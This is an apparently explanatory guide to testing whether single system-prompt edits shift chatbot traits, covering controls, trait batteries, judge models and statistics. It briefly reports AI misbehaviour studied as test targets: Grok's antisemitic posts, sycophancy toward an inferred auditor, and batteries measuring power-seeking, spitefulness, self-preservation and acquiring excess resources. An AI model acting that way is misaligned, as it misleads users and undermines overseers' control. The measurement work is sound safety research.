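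Position can matter as much as wording. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, making the positive instruction longer lowered scores by 6.7 points, and moving the key requirement later lowered them by 18.2, nearly as much as the worst wording did. Other studies differ on how position affects compliance. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports that most models follow earlier items in a list more reliably, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral models do better on later ones. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) reports no consistent relationship across models. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), moving the same block of rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini Flash.

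These position studies measured whether models obeyed, so they don't directly show what happens to side effects. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) comes closer because it concerns flattery. The researchers put the same instruction in either the first or second turn of a conversation and measured how often two small models gave in when challenged. Placing it in the first turn raised the rate by 14.3 points in one model, which could be chance (p = 0.085), and lowered it by 7.8 points in the other. A tester should therefore put the line where it will appear in the product and also try one or two other positions. If the target trait and the side effect both shrink when the line moves, the model is probably just following the line less.

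Testing the opposite instruction helps show whether an instruction's content causes the shift. If asking for bluntness raises hostility and asking for tact lowers it, the content probably matters. If both raise it, any instruction about tone may have that effect. But if a chatbot is hostile in only 1% of answers without either instruction, that rate can barely fall, so asking for tact may appear to do nothing. A graded hostility score leaves more room to measure a decrease than a count of hostile answers.

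Ren and colleagues also tried a line stating that the user had no preference about the unrelated matter. The unrelated choice still shifted with the risk preference in 37.7% to 76.3% of 477 simulated settings, depending on the model. A line stating a definite preference cut this to at most 3.6%, but it could also weaken the intended effect. In Qwen3-32B, a preference for muted colors also reduced risk-taking, and only 82% of the intended effect remained. The experiment concerned simulated users rather than assistants, but it suggests that a developer can't assume that adding "but stay as polite as before" will cancel a side effect without testing that line too.

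### Keeping the production context

As the Grok case suggests, a realistic test includes everything the model receives in production: the whole system prompt, earlier turns, retrieved posts or documents, and the tools it can use. Testing with a bare question and a one-line system prompt measures the line's effect in a setting no user will encounter.

*Mind the GAP* (2026) reports that a model can write safe text and still use tools unsafely. For each scenario, the researchers kept the role, the tools and the main system prompt fixed and changed only the ending, which was empty, a reminder to check authorization before acting, or encouragement to use every available tool. A line about being thorough could lead a model to open more private records without changing the tone of its answers, and only a test with working tools would reveal this.

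Documents that reach the model through tools can also contain instructions. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), the same rule appears either in the user's request or only in an internal document, such as a finance procedure requiring two signatures before a payment. A third version has no rule and permits the payment, which reveals when a model has become too cautious. A tester checking whether a new line makes an assistant careless could run all three versions with and without the line.

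The model's own earlier replies are part of the context too. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaced past replies with neutral text to see how much they influenced the outcome. Because this also shortened the conversation, the paper added a version in which the neutral text matched the length of each original reply. The length-matched version applies the neutral-line control to a conversation. This comparison would show, for example, whether an instruction to be blunt is harmful by itself or mainly after the model has already been rude once.

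The tester can also vary the context by running the prompt with and without the line on both polite and hostile threads, which makes four conditions. The interaction between line and context shows whether hostile threads make the line more dangerous. The tester should save the retrieved posts and search results and give both versions the same copies. When a real conversation is replayed, the customer's third message may make no sense, because it responded to the old chatbot's second answer and the new answer may be different. Generating only the next reply avoids this problem, and a simulated customer can cover longer conversations, though less realistically.

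### What published prompt experiments found

Commey tested additions that many developers would consider harmless improvements. The experiment used two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and three sets of 30 cases. The sets tested data output in a strict format, answers that cite supplied documents, and compliance with various instructions. The baseline was a task prompt with a minimal system prompt. Commey compared it with four alternatives: a short wrapper about following instructions, generic rules at the end of the user's message, a full "improved" system prompt, and general guidance written to avoid conflict with the task. The table shows how many of the 30 cases passed every check.

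| Task and model | Baseline | Wrapper | Generic rules | Full prompt | Non-conflicting guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction, Llama | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Data extraction, Qwen | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Cited answers, Llama | 19 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Cited answers, Qwen | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Instructions, Llama | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Instructions, Qwen | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

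The same generic rules raised Qwen's extraction score from 4 to 22 but cut its score for cited answers from 26 to 9, a drop that a developer who tested only extraction would have missed. The 95% confidence intervals for 26 and 9 don't overlap, so the drop is probably real. Llama's decline from 19 to 16 under the non-conflicting guidance could easily be chance.

The experiment is good evidence that an apparently harmless addition can damage something else, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of single lines. Commey added whole blocks of text, ran each case once and had no neutral block of equal length for comparison. The generic rules were added to the user's message, while the full prompt replaced the system prompt, so differences between those two conditions could come from content, position or both. The checks for cited answers looked for citation markers and expected terms, so a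 model could fail them by changing its format without becoming less faithful to the documents.

*Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) used regression to estimate how different kinds of system-prompt components relate to performance across languages. Components about behavior, role and style were associated with lower accuracy and consistency. The researchers' reading of the outputs suggests this may be partly because the model sometimes prioritized matching the style over doing the task. That would be a side effect without any change of persona.

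An ablation that finds no effect can also mislead. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) removed background conditions and the description of causes from test questions. Accuracy in five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The missing text was essential for solving the problems properly, but surface patterns in the questions revealed the answers. Similarly, removing a bluntness line may appear to do nothing if none of the test prompts would provoke a hostile answer with or without it. Including some prompts already known to provoke hostility shows whether the test could have detected a change.

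### Asking the model which line matters

Showing the model its prompt and asking which part affects its answers would take much less work. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested this against real ablations. They divided a prompt into three components, removed each in turn, and recorded how often the model's answer changed. Then they asked the same model which removal would matter most.

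Six leading models averaged 0.812 out of 1 on this task, but always guessing the most common answer can also score well. For their main comparison, Zeng and colleagues therefore subtracted the score of a simple guesser, so 0 means no better than guessing from overall frequencies. Across nine kinds of question about a model's own behavior, the best of 18 models scored only 0.147.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 misjudged which part of a prompt had most influenced its answers. The prompt contained a jigsaw puzzle problem whose correct answer was one hour, followed by an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. Opus picked that instruction, but it had ignored it and answered "1" in all five samples, and removing the instruction changed nothing. Removing the request for an answer in hours changed all five answers, mostly to 60. A person reading the prompt could easily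 make the same mistake and blame the line that sounds most suspicious.

Jiang and colleagues removed the words of a prompt one at a time and measured how much the probability of the model's original response changed. They also asked the model whether removing a word would change the response's claims or numbers. For words with substantial influence, the model answered no in 9.1% to 68.0% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. Some of these answers may be reasonable, because the measurement also picks up changes in phrasing. For a trait such as hostility, though, phrasing is much of what a tester wants to measure.

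Zeng and colleagues conclude from preliminary trials that self-reports can suggest useful hypotheses, though the benefit was small. A tester might therefore ask the model which lines look risky and include those lines in a factorial test, but the model's answer isn't a reason to leave any other line out.

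## Choosing the traits and writing the test battery

Even a clean comparison between two prompts can reveal changes only in the traits the tester scores. Anthropic at first missed the damage from its 25-word limit for this reason. A trait battery, a fixed set of test prompts and scoring rules covering many traits, makes such misses less likely. The tester settles both the battery and the target trait before the first run.

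In October 2026, Hunter and colleagues published a battery of 3,683 test questions covering 24 traits, with at least 100 questions for each. They built it to study how changing one trait affects others, so a developer checking a product's prompt would have to adapt it, but would face much the same problems they did.

### Which traits to include

The obvious candidates are the traits that the implied-persona hypothesis predicts will shift. For the customer-service developer's instruction to be blunt, these might be hostility, impatience and arrogance.

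Research on human personality can suggest traits to test that a developer wouldn't think of. Hunter and colleagues matched their traits to the nearest human ones and listed the known correlations. In people, for example, honesty-humility (a mix of sincerity and modesty) correlates at about −0.4 with narcissism, so a developer who adds a line asking for more self-promotion should also test honesty. Human correlations are only a rough guide. They didn't predict that fine-tuning a model to be more certain would make it much less agreeable, and some traits, such as a model's interest in its own preservation, have no clear human counterpart.

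Some traits are harmful enough to test for regardless of what the instruction says. xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on an instruction to match the tone of a post, and few people reading that instruction would have listed antisemitism as an associated trait. The 24-trait battery includes compliance with requests to harm a particular person, along with spitefulness, power-seeking and sycophancy (flattering users or telling them what they want to hear).

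The battery should also include traits that the tester expects not to change. Concern for animals and confidence in judgments about beauty, both among the 24 traits, have no obvious connection to bluntness. If they shift as much as hostility does, the cause is probably something more general than an irritable persona.

The customer-service developer would need to add carefulness, which is not among the 24 traits. The battery should also include ordinary measures of task performance, since a test of character alone could easily have missed the harm done by the Claude Code limit.

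### Questions that give a trait a chance to show

Almost any chatbot will politely answer a customer who asks about opening hours, so that question is a poor test of hostility. Hostility is more likely to show in a reply to a customer who writes for the third time about a missing refund and blames the chatbot for it.

For each trait, Hunter and colleagues wrote scenarios, and a model generated questions from them. They also wrote two system prompts, one calling for the trait and one for its opposite. Each question has two reference answers, one for each prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of them. These pairs are a useful check on the questions, because a question can't be used to measure hostility if an answer written to be hostile looks much like one written to be friendly.

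Even a good question sometimes gets an answer unrelated to the trait, so the judge model worked in two stages. It first rated how much evidence each answer gave about the trait, from 0 to 100, and the researchers discarded answers below 50. It then scored the remaining answers on the trait itself, also from 0 to 100. Without the first stage, the judge would have to give arbitrary carefulness scores to answers that had no occasion for care, which would add noise to the average.

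The first stage can bias the comparison when the edit changes the length of answers. Suppose the bluntness line makes half the answers too short to rate for carefulness. The judge discards them, so the average for the new prompt comes only from the longer answers, which may well be the more careful ones. A tester should report how many answers the judge discarded for each version of the prompt, and check whether the result holds on questions where the judge kept the answers from both versions.

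### Keeping the traits apart

Questions that test two traits at once can make a side effect appear when there is none. Suppose the hostility set has 100 questions, and 20 of them ask for a verdict on the customer's own plan, such as "Is it stupid to open the casing myself?" The judge scores a blunt "yes" as an insult, which raises the hostility score on each of those 20 answers by 30 points, while the other 80 answers are no more hostile than before. Average hostility goes up by 6 points, and the tester reports an off-target shift. But those 20 questions measured directness, which the developer wanted to increase.

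Hunter and colleagues used a five-stage process to find and replace such questions:

1. Check that the judges return no score when a question and answer are clearly irrelevant to the trait.
2. Score every reference answer on every other trait as well as its own.
3. Remove a question if its two reference answers differ too much on more than one unintended trait.
4. Have a model rewrite the removed questions, score the new versions and keep those with the least overlap.
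5. Generate fresh questions, using the surviving ones as examples, until each set is back to its full size.

The second stage would reveal the flaw in the question about the casing. If its hostile reference answer scored 90 for directness and its friendly one scored 20, the question would separate direct answers from indirect ones almost as well as it separates hostile answers from friendly ones.

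The question might still pass the third stage, which allows overlap with one unintended trait. That may be reasonable in a survey of 24 traits, but in a test of a one-line edit, the overlapping trait could be the one the edit is meant to change. A tester who knows the target trait should remove every question whose reference answers differ much on it.

The process also checks reference answers, but the tested model may answer in ways that nobody anticipated. It also cannot separate traits that overlap by definition, such as power-seeking and self-preservation, which Hunter and colleagues expected to shift together. If almost every realistic question about hostility also involves directness, strict filtering leaves only artificial questions. It would then be better to keep the realistic questions in their own set and report their results separately.

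### Rubrics and judge models

A rubric defines what the judge should count. For the bluntness line, a hostility rubric could list insults, mockery and blame, and state that shortness alone doesn't make an answer hostile. Precise rubrics seem to help. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) found that gaps in the rubric distorted judges' scores for creative writing, where the rubrics were holistic, but hardly affected scores for role-playing tasks, where the rubrics specified exact point deductions. The rubric's wording should also stay the same throughout. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that small changes to a rubric can alter a judge's safety verdicts even when the behavior is the same.

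A judge that scores several traits at once may let one impression affect every score. Psychologists call this the halo effect in human raters, and *Curse of Knowledge* found that models also tend to give similar scores across dimensions even when an answer is objectively weaker on some of them. This is a serious problem for testing the implied-persona hypothesis, because the judge may mark a curt answer down for warmth, honesty and care on the basis of one bad impression, and the result will look as if a whole unpleasant character had appeared.

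The usual remedy is to ask about one trait at a time, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) did in its main runs. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested this on student essays and found that a separate request for each dimension halved the halo effect. When judges see two answers side by side, the order can also affect their judgments. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) withheld the labels from its human raters and showed them the two responses in random order.

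Judges differ greatly in severity. Sunkavalli had 12 models score essays and found a spread of 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, although all 12 correlated with human scores about equally well (0.47 to 0.56). A constant difference in severity mostly cancels when the tester subtracts one prompt's score from the other's, but a change in the judge partway through does not. All five version changes Sunkavalli examined shifted the scores, by up to 133 points, so a developer who scored the old prompt last month and the new one today could mistake the effect of a judge update for a side effect of the new prompt. Scoring both sets of answers together avoids this. Rescoring a fixed sample from time to time helps detect such changes; in Sunkavalli's test, 20 essays were enough to catch four of the five.

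Hunter and colleagues used GPT-5.6-luna for all their scores. To check it, they had Claude Haiku 5.5 rescore 1,200 answers, 50 for each trait. The two judges agreed for 98% of the answers on whether there was enough evidence to score, and their scores had a pooled rank correlation of 0.92. Pooling may overstate how well the judges agree within each trait. If most answers score low on spitefulness and high on agreeableness, two judges can agree on that difference and still disagree about which answers are more spiteful. The correlations for individual traits, which ranged from 0.69 to 0.95, are a better guide to how well the scoring works for each trait.

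Two models can also make the same mistake, and Hunter and colleagues compared the scores with human judgment only through spot-checks. More thorough checks elsewhere have had mixed results, and a judge that works well for one trait can be nearly useless for another. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), human and model ratings of 300 individual answers correlated at 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference, a trait close to flattery.

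Raters can agree on a total score but disagree about the reasons for it. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5 with 50 human raters and found a correlation of 0.84 for overall scores, but agreement on which specific faults were present was only 0.11, where 1 is perfect. The specific fault is usually what matters when measuring off-target shifts.

Human ratings aren't always a firm standard either. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, the judge agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. Agreement was lowest on several aspects of style, where the annotators also disagreed among themselves. If people can't agree on whether an answer is condescending, a more capable judge won't help, and the rubric probably needs a more concrete criterion.

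It is safer to use a judge from a different model family than the model being tested. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* reports that judges favored their own family even under objective criteria, passing wrong answers up to 50% of the time. Repeating the same judgment many times doesn't remove this bias because, as Sunkavalli points out, repetition makes the score more stable but no more accurate.

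### Floors and ceilings

A trait that starts near the top or bottom of its scale has almost no room to move further in that direction, so it may look stable when it isn't. For example, a chatbot that is rarely hostile can hardly become less hostile. Hunter and colleagues treated a trait as being at the floor or ceiling if more than half of its baseline scores were 5 or below, or 95 or above. In one of their analyses, they excluded near-zero effects on such traits for this reason.

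They also changed the scale so that small differences near the ends would count for more. For a judge's score s, the calculation is:

q = (s + 0.5) / 101

stretched score = log(q / (1 − q))

On this scale, a rise from 1 to 5 counts as 1.34, while a rise from 50 to 54 counts as 0.16. The researchers then averaged over the questions and divided by the trait's standard deviation to put all traits in comparable units. Stretching the low end of the scale makes sense for harmful traits, where going from almost never to occasionally can matter a lot. But it also magnifies the effect of a judge's arbitrary choice between a 1 and a 5, and it can't recover a change that the questions could not elicit.

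Harder questions can reveal changes that easy ones miss. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reminder helps models follow strict output formats after long programming sessions. Their first five tasks were so easy that the model passed all 900 trials, with or without the reminder. They then wrote nine harder tasks, tried them without the reminder, and kept the four with pass rates between 30% and 90%. The pass rate on those four without a reminder was 82%, which left room for improvement.

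A tester can run the same kind of pilot on the old prompt. It would be a mistake to require a mid-scale baseline for a harmful trait such as hostility, since a good chatbot should score near the bottom. For these traits, the tester can use the reference answers, or a deliberately hostile system prompt, to check that the questions would detect hostility if it appeared.

### Personality questionnaires

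Giving a model a personality questionnaire takes far fewer resources than judging thousands of its answers. The Big Five Inventory has 44 short statements, and a model can rate itself on all of them in moments. But a change in these ratings may not mean a change in behavior.

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested this on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used steering so they could add the same direction to a model's activations while it filled in a questionnaire and while it played a game. One of the two questionnaires was the Big Five Inventory, scored for the personality profile typical of people who take risks. The other asked how likely the model would be to do each of 30 risky things, such as gambling.

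In one game, the model chose how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over, knowing that some would end the round with a large loss. In the other, it chose how many times to pump a balloon that earned money with each pump but could burst. The researchers measured how strongly the model favored a number above half the maximum.

They built directions from descriptions of people, from the model's own bolder and more cautious choices in the games, and from direct instructions about playing them. The descriptions were either of risk-takers (someone who "seeks thrills and adventure") or of the matching Big Five profile. They compared each effect with those of eight random directions and counted it only if it lay more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random average, on the intended side.

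| Source of the direction | Effect on the games | Effect on the questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Trait descriptions | 0 of 40 tests | 31 of 40 tests |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 tests | Usually no larger than chance |
| Instructions about the games | 11 of 16 tests | 24 of 32 tests |

The 40 tests in the first row come from five ways of building the direction, four models and two games or questionnaires. Trait descriptions made the models describe themselves as bolder but did not make them play more boldly, and stronger steering did not eliminate this difference.

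Instructions seemed to affect both, but partly for a trivial reason. One instruction told the model to flip as many cards as possible, and a direction built from it may simply push the model toward large numbers. After the researchers removed such cues from the directions, 32% of the effect on the games remained.

The study also tested prompts, which developers use more often than steering. Kocielnik and colleagues gave the models the same texts as system prompts and calculated the games' share of the combined effect on games and questionnaires, so 0.5 means an equal effect on both. The median was 0.51 for the instructions and 0.15 for the trait descriptions. A prompt describing a bold person changed play somewhat, but it changed questionnaire answers five or six times as much. If this holds for other traits, "You are a blunt person" could change a model's questionnaire answers far more than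 its treatment of customers.

The zero is limited evidence because the study covers one trait in fairly small models, and each game consists of a single decision announced in advance. The balloon game is also an unreliable measure, since the models gave only about 4% of their probability to valid answers. Directions built from choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other, so neither game can represent risk-taking in general. Measures of risk-taking also diverge in people, whose answers on different risk questionnaires agree with each other better than with their behavior.

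A questionnaire can still suggest which traits to examine, but its results aren't enough to approve a prompt for release. Kocielnik and colleagues combined directions to make a model report more caution while taking more risk, or the reverse. This worked in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model.

### Cues about who is asking

A test question also contains hints about who is asking it. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six leading models standard political questionnaires and varied only a short opening statement about the asker. Without that statement, the models answered more like Democrats than Republicans on 70% to 77% of the 500 most partisan survey questions. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, this share fell to 14% to 43%, a drop of 28 to 62 percentage points depending on the model.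 When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose only to 85% to 93%.

One explanation is that the models already assumed the plain questionnaire came from someone who wanted liberal answers. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer the person wanted to hear, without stating that person's identity, the models chose the one favored by Democrats 75% of the time. When asked to describe the person, they nearly always suggested a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format.

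The conservative statement, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", may have had a large effect partly because it worked as an instruction to give a conservative answer. The researchers accept that some of this probably happened. The models that leaned furthest left also shifted furthest right, which fits the researchers' account, but those models had more room to move. The experiment still shows that a score from one version of the questionnaire isn't a fixed property of the model.

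This complicates tests like The New York Times's comparison of Grok's old prompts. Grok's answers might differ between prompts because of a change in how far it accommodates the person asking, like the one Timoneda found between two versions, rather than a change in its default position.

Törnberg and Schimmel recommend varying the asker's identity and reporting how much the answers change. For the customer-service chatbot, the tester could write the questions as ordinary messages from customers, some of whom seem polite, angry or expert. Multiple-choice questions are easier to score, but real customers rarely send them.

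### Testing inside a long session

Most test batteries ask each question in a new conversation, whereas a programming assistant may work with the same person for hours. Ding and colleagues tested what difference this makes, using 57 real programming-assistant sessions donated by 29 people. They copied a session at a chosen point, asked a question in the copy and threw the copy away, so the question could not affect later measurements.

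Their 25 questions covered matters such as the model's identity, experiences and preferences, for example its favorite programming language. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 3. An answer that disclaimed personal preferences, as the models usually did in a new chat, scored 3, and one that simply named Python as a favorite scored 0. For comparison, the researchers replaced the session with meaningless filler text of the same length and with the same number of turns:

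shift = average score after filler − average score after the real session

One study ran the same session of 1,242 user turns through 23 models from ten organizations and measured nearly all of them at 12 points. On the five questions about coding, 17 of the 23 models shifted by at least 0.30. Among the models measured at all 12 points, shifts ranged from −0.15 to +0.83. Five factual questions, such as 7 times 8, served as controls, and the shift on them was exactly zero in 21 of the 22 models tested.

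Naming a favorite language is harmless in itself, but the session also changed other behavior. When a prompt late in the session asked for one command with no introduction, Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies were 13.8 times as long as after filler. Several models from other companies also wrote much longer replies.

In this study, the shifts mostly appeared early in a session rather than building up over hours. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shifted by the first step, Haiku 4.5 by the fifth and Sonnet 4.6 by the 25th, while Opus 4.1 showed no clear shift in 1,500 steps. Across all 57 sessions, the shift was slightly smaller toward the end than at the beginning. A single-question test would miss it because no session precedes the question, but a tester with a small budget could learn a good deal by probing after a few dozen steps. Shifts in other traits might build up more slowly, so a few late probes are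 still worthwhile.

The size of the shift is less certain than its existence. Across all sessions, the main judge gave Claude Sonnet 5 an average shift of +0.165, but the averages from five judges ranged from −0.116 to +0.166. The judges agreed more on which models shifted most. Newer models also varied widely in tests added in September 2026, with Claude Opus 5 shifting by 1.20 and GPT-6 by almost nothing. Every model in the 23-model comparison continued a session that Claude had written, so the results for other companies' models partly reflect exposure to another model's style.

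Ding and colleagues varied the session but did not test one-line edits to the system prompt. To learn whether a line's side effects depend on the session, a tester could reuse the four-condition design for polite and hostile threads, replacing those threads with a real session and filler. The line may well have less influence in a long session. For all four Claude models tested, a reminder that the assistant has no personal preferences worked 0.15 to 0.43 points better in a recent exchange than in the system prompt, although the version in the exchange also included a short formatting example.

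The neutral-line control is just as necessary here. In a test on Claude Sonnet 5, the same reminder raised the average score from 1.54 to 2.91, but reminders about unrelated matters, such as writing headings or converting units, raised it to between 1.90 and 2.16.

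## Telling a real shift from noise

A chatbot rarely gives the same answer twice, so two sets of scores will differ even when the prompt hasn't changed. If hostility rises by 3 points after a developer adds the bluntness line, the line may have caused the rise, but running the old prompt again might have produced the same result.

### The noise floor

The noise floor is the size of the differences that appear when nothing relevant has changed. The simplest way to estimate it is to run the unchanged prompt twice on the whole battery and compare the scores. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, did the equivalent for fine-tuning. Forty versions of two small open models each answered the same set of questions twice. The questions were about whether they would take more resources or influence than their task needed. The two runs typically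 differed by about 3 percentage points, so a 3-point shift on this test could easily be noise.

Kaplan also calculated a 95% confidence interval for each of the 40 gaps. Two intervals excluded zero, which is the number expected by chance. If ten had, the intervals would have been too narrow to trust. Moving an unchanged model to a different server also shifted its score by up to about 3 points, so it is best to run both prompts on the same server where possible.

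Running the old prompt twice captures only the randomness in the answers. The neutral-line controls add the effect of inserting arbitrary text. Here are some invented results for the customer-service chatbot:

| Version | Hostile answers | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt, first run | 4.0% | – |
| Old prompt, second run | 4.8% | +0.8 |
| Neutral line about office hours | 5.1% | +1.1 |
| Neutral line about parking | 3.4% | −0.6 |
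| Neutral line about holidays | 5.5% | +1.5 |
| Bluntness line | 9.2% | +5.2 |

The tester would report that the bluntness line raised hostility by 5.2 points, while the neutral lines changed it by −0.6 to +1.5. A rise of only 1.4 points would have been within the neutral lines' range, so the tester would have had no reason to blame bluntness. But three neutral lines give only a rough range, and a fourth might have fallen outside it.

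The neutral part of a shift can be large. When Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on three datasets designed to bring out no particular trait, its traits shifted about half as much as in a typical side effect. Prompt lines may behave differently, but a tester can't assume the neutral part is small.

### Pairing the scores and counting the prompts

The noise floor from repeated runs doesn't include the variation that comes from the choice of test prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. Even if each model gave the same answers on every run, another 100 questions could easily reverse their order. A developer cares about the messages customers will send next month, so the error bar has to include this variation between prompts.

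A standard error calculated across test prompts does allow for it. The tester subtracts the two versions' scores for each prompt, finds the standard deviation of those differences, and divides by the square root of the number of prompts:

standard error = standard deviation of the differences / √(number of prompts)

Suppose hostility rises by 3 points on average over 500 prompts, and the per-prompt differences have a standard deviation of 20. The standard error is 0.9, and the 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side, runs from 1.2 to 4.8 points. If the tester ignores the pairing and compares the two averages, the interval depends on the spread of scores within each version. With a standard deviation of 30 for each, the standard error is 1.9 and the interval runs from −0.7 to 6.7, which includes zero. The same data give a narrower interval when paired because pairing removes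 the variation that the two versions share. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing wherever possible, since it requires no extra data.

Suppose the tester samples five answers to each of the 500 prompts from each version. It is tempting to treat these as 2,500 independent comparisons. But five answers to the same furious customer all reflect whatever is provoking about that message, so a second answer adds less information than an answer to a new message would. If differences from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the comparisons are worth about 833 independent ones:

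2,500 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 833

If 2,500 comparisons came from only 10 prompts, with 250 samples each, they would give about as much information as 20 independent comparisons. The remedy is to average the differences within each prompt, then calculate the standard error from those averages, of which there would be 500 if the comparisons came from 500 prompts.

Paraphrases of one question need the same treatment. Kaplan had another model write six for each question and found that the correlation among them multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. Kaplan therefore calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, 10,000 times. Miller found a similar problem with DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. The standard error was 0.44 when Miller treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he grouped them by passage.

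Repeated samples still help, because averaging them removes some of the randomness in the answers. In Miller's example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. After that, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, and only new questions reduce it. Wang found that when comparing similar models, randomness in the answers usually adds more uncertainty than the choice of questions, so a few repeats are probably worthwhile. But Wang's data come entirely from tasks with right and wrong answers, and trait scores may differ.

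Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is not a good substitute. At temperature zero, a model always picks the most likely next token. If the bluntness line raised the chance of a hostile reply to some message from 10% to 40%, the model could still reply politely at temperature zero both with and without the line. Miller advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise, partly because it can increase the variation between questions.

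Using several neutral lines produces more than two versions to compare. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired method to this case using repeated-measures analysis of variance, which gives the same answer as a paired t-test when there are two versions.

### How many test prompts are enough

Power is the chance that a test detects a shift of a given size if the shift is real. Testers commonly aim for 80% power at a 5% significance level, which means accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no shift. The smallest shift a test can detect with 80% power is 2.8 standard errors. With the standard error of 0.9 above, that is about 2.5 points.

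Suppose a chatbot completes 70% of its tasks, and the developer wants to detect a fall to 67%, about the size of the drop Anthropic reported for Claude Code. If each prompt version gets its own random set of tasks, the number needed per version is:

n = 7.85 × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 0.03² ≈ 3,750

The 7.85 is 2.8 squared, before rounding. The two products are the variances of a pass-or-fail score at 70% and 67%.

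If both versions attempt the same tasks, only the tasks on which they disagree matter. Suppose they disagree on 10%, with the new prompt failing 6.5% that the old one passed and passing 3.5% that the old one failed. The net fall is 3 points, and the number of tasks is:

n = 7.85 × (0.10 − 0.03²) / 0.03² ≈ 860

Both the 70% and the 10% are assumptions, and the 10% makes a big difference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) provides a rough check. It collects 1,707 published comparisons between models and compressed versions of them, which store the model's numbers less precisely to save computing power. The median disagreement was 12%, and the middle half of the comparisons fell between 6.4% and 22.5%. The table applies the same formula to these rates.

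| Tasks on which the versions disagree | Tasks needed to detect a 3-point fall |
|---|---|
| 6.4% | 550 |
| 10% | 860 |
| 12% | 1,040 |
| 22.5% | 1,950 |

Editing a prompt may change answers at a different rate than compressing a model does, so a tester should measure the disagreement between the old and new prompts in a pilot. Running the unchanged prompt twice gives a rough idea of it. If those two runs disagree on 20% of tasks because the answers vary randomly, the old and new prompts are unlikely to disagree on only 10%. Averaging several answers per task would then reduce the number of tasks needed.

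Detecting a shift half as large takes roughly four times as many tasks. With 30 questions and six paraphrases of each, Kaplan could detect a shift of about 3 points in a model that nearly always gave the desired answer. For models with more variable answers, the smallest detectable shift was between about 6.5 and 11 points. Kaplan estimated that detecting a 5-point shift in those models would take 50 to 140 questions. A better judge would have helped much less than more questions, because the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise.

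### Testing many traits at once

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the line has no effect. Testers usually call a result significant when this is below 5%. With one trait, that gives a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 24 independent traits and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71%

A battery this size would produce 1.2 false alarms on average. A developer who tests every edit on it and rejects any edit with a significant result would reject most harmless edits.

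The 71% figure assumes that the tests are independent. If the judge scores the same answers for several traits, a batch that happens to contain many curt replies can raise the scores for hostility, impatience and arrogance together. The chance of at least one false alarm is then below 71%, but false alarms are more likely to occur in groups of related traits, which is the pattern the implied-persona hypothesis predicts. Using separate questions for each trait, as Hunter and colleagues did, largely avoids this problem. Real shifts in different traits would still be related; in their data, three underlying factors accounted for about half the variation among traits.

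The strictest common correction, named after Bonferroni, divides 5% by the number of tests, so each of 24 traits would need a p-value below 0.2%. This limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%, but it misses many real shifts. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported shifts that are false. It works like this for a 5% limit:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
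2. Give each one a threshold equal to its rank, divided by the number of tests, times 0.05.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is at or below its threshold.
4. Report that trait and every trait above it.

Suppose a tester checks six traits and gets these invented results:

| Rank | Trait | p-value | Threshold | Report it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hostility | 0.001 | 0.008 | Yes |
| 2 | Impatience | 0.019 | 0.017 | Yes |
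| 3 | Carefulness | 0.022 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 4 | Arrogance | 0.041 | 0.033 | No |
| 5 | Flattery | 0.200 | 0.042 | No |
| 6 | Concern for animals | 0.700 | 0.050 | No |

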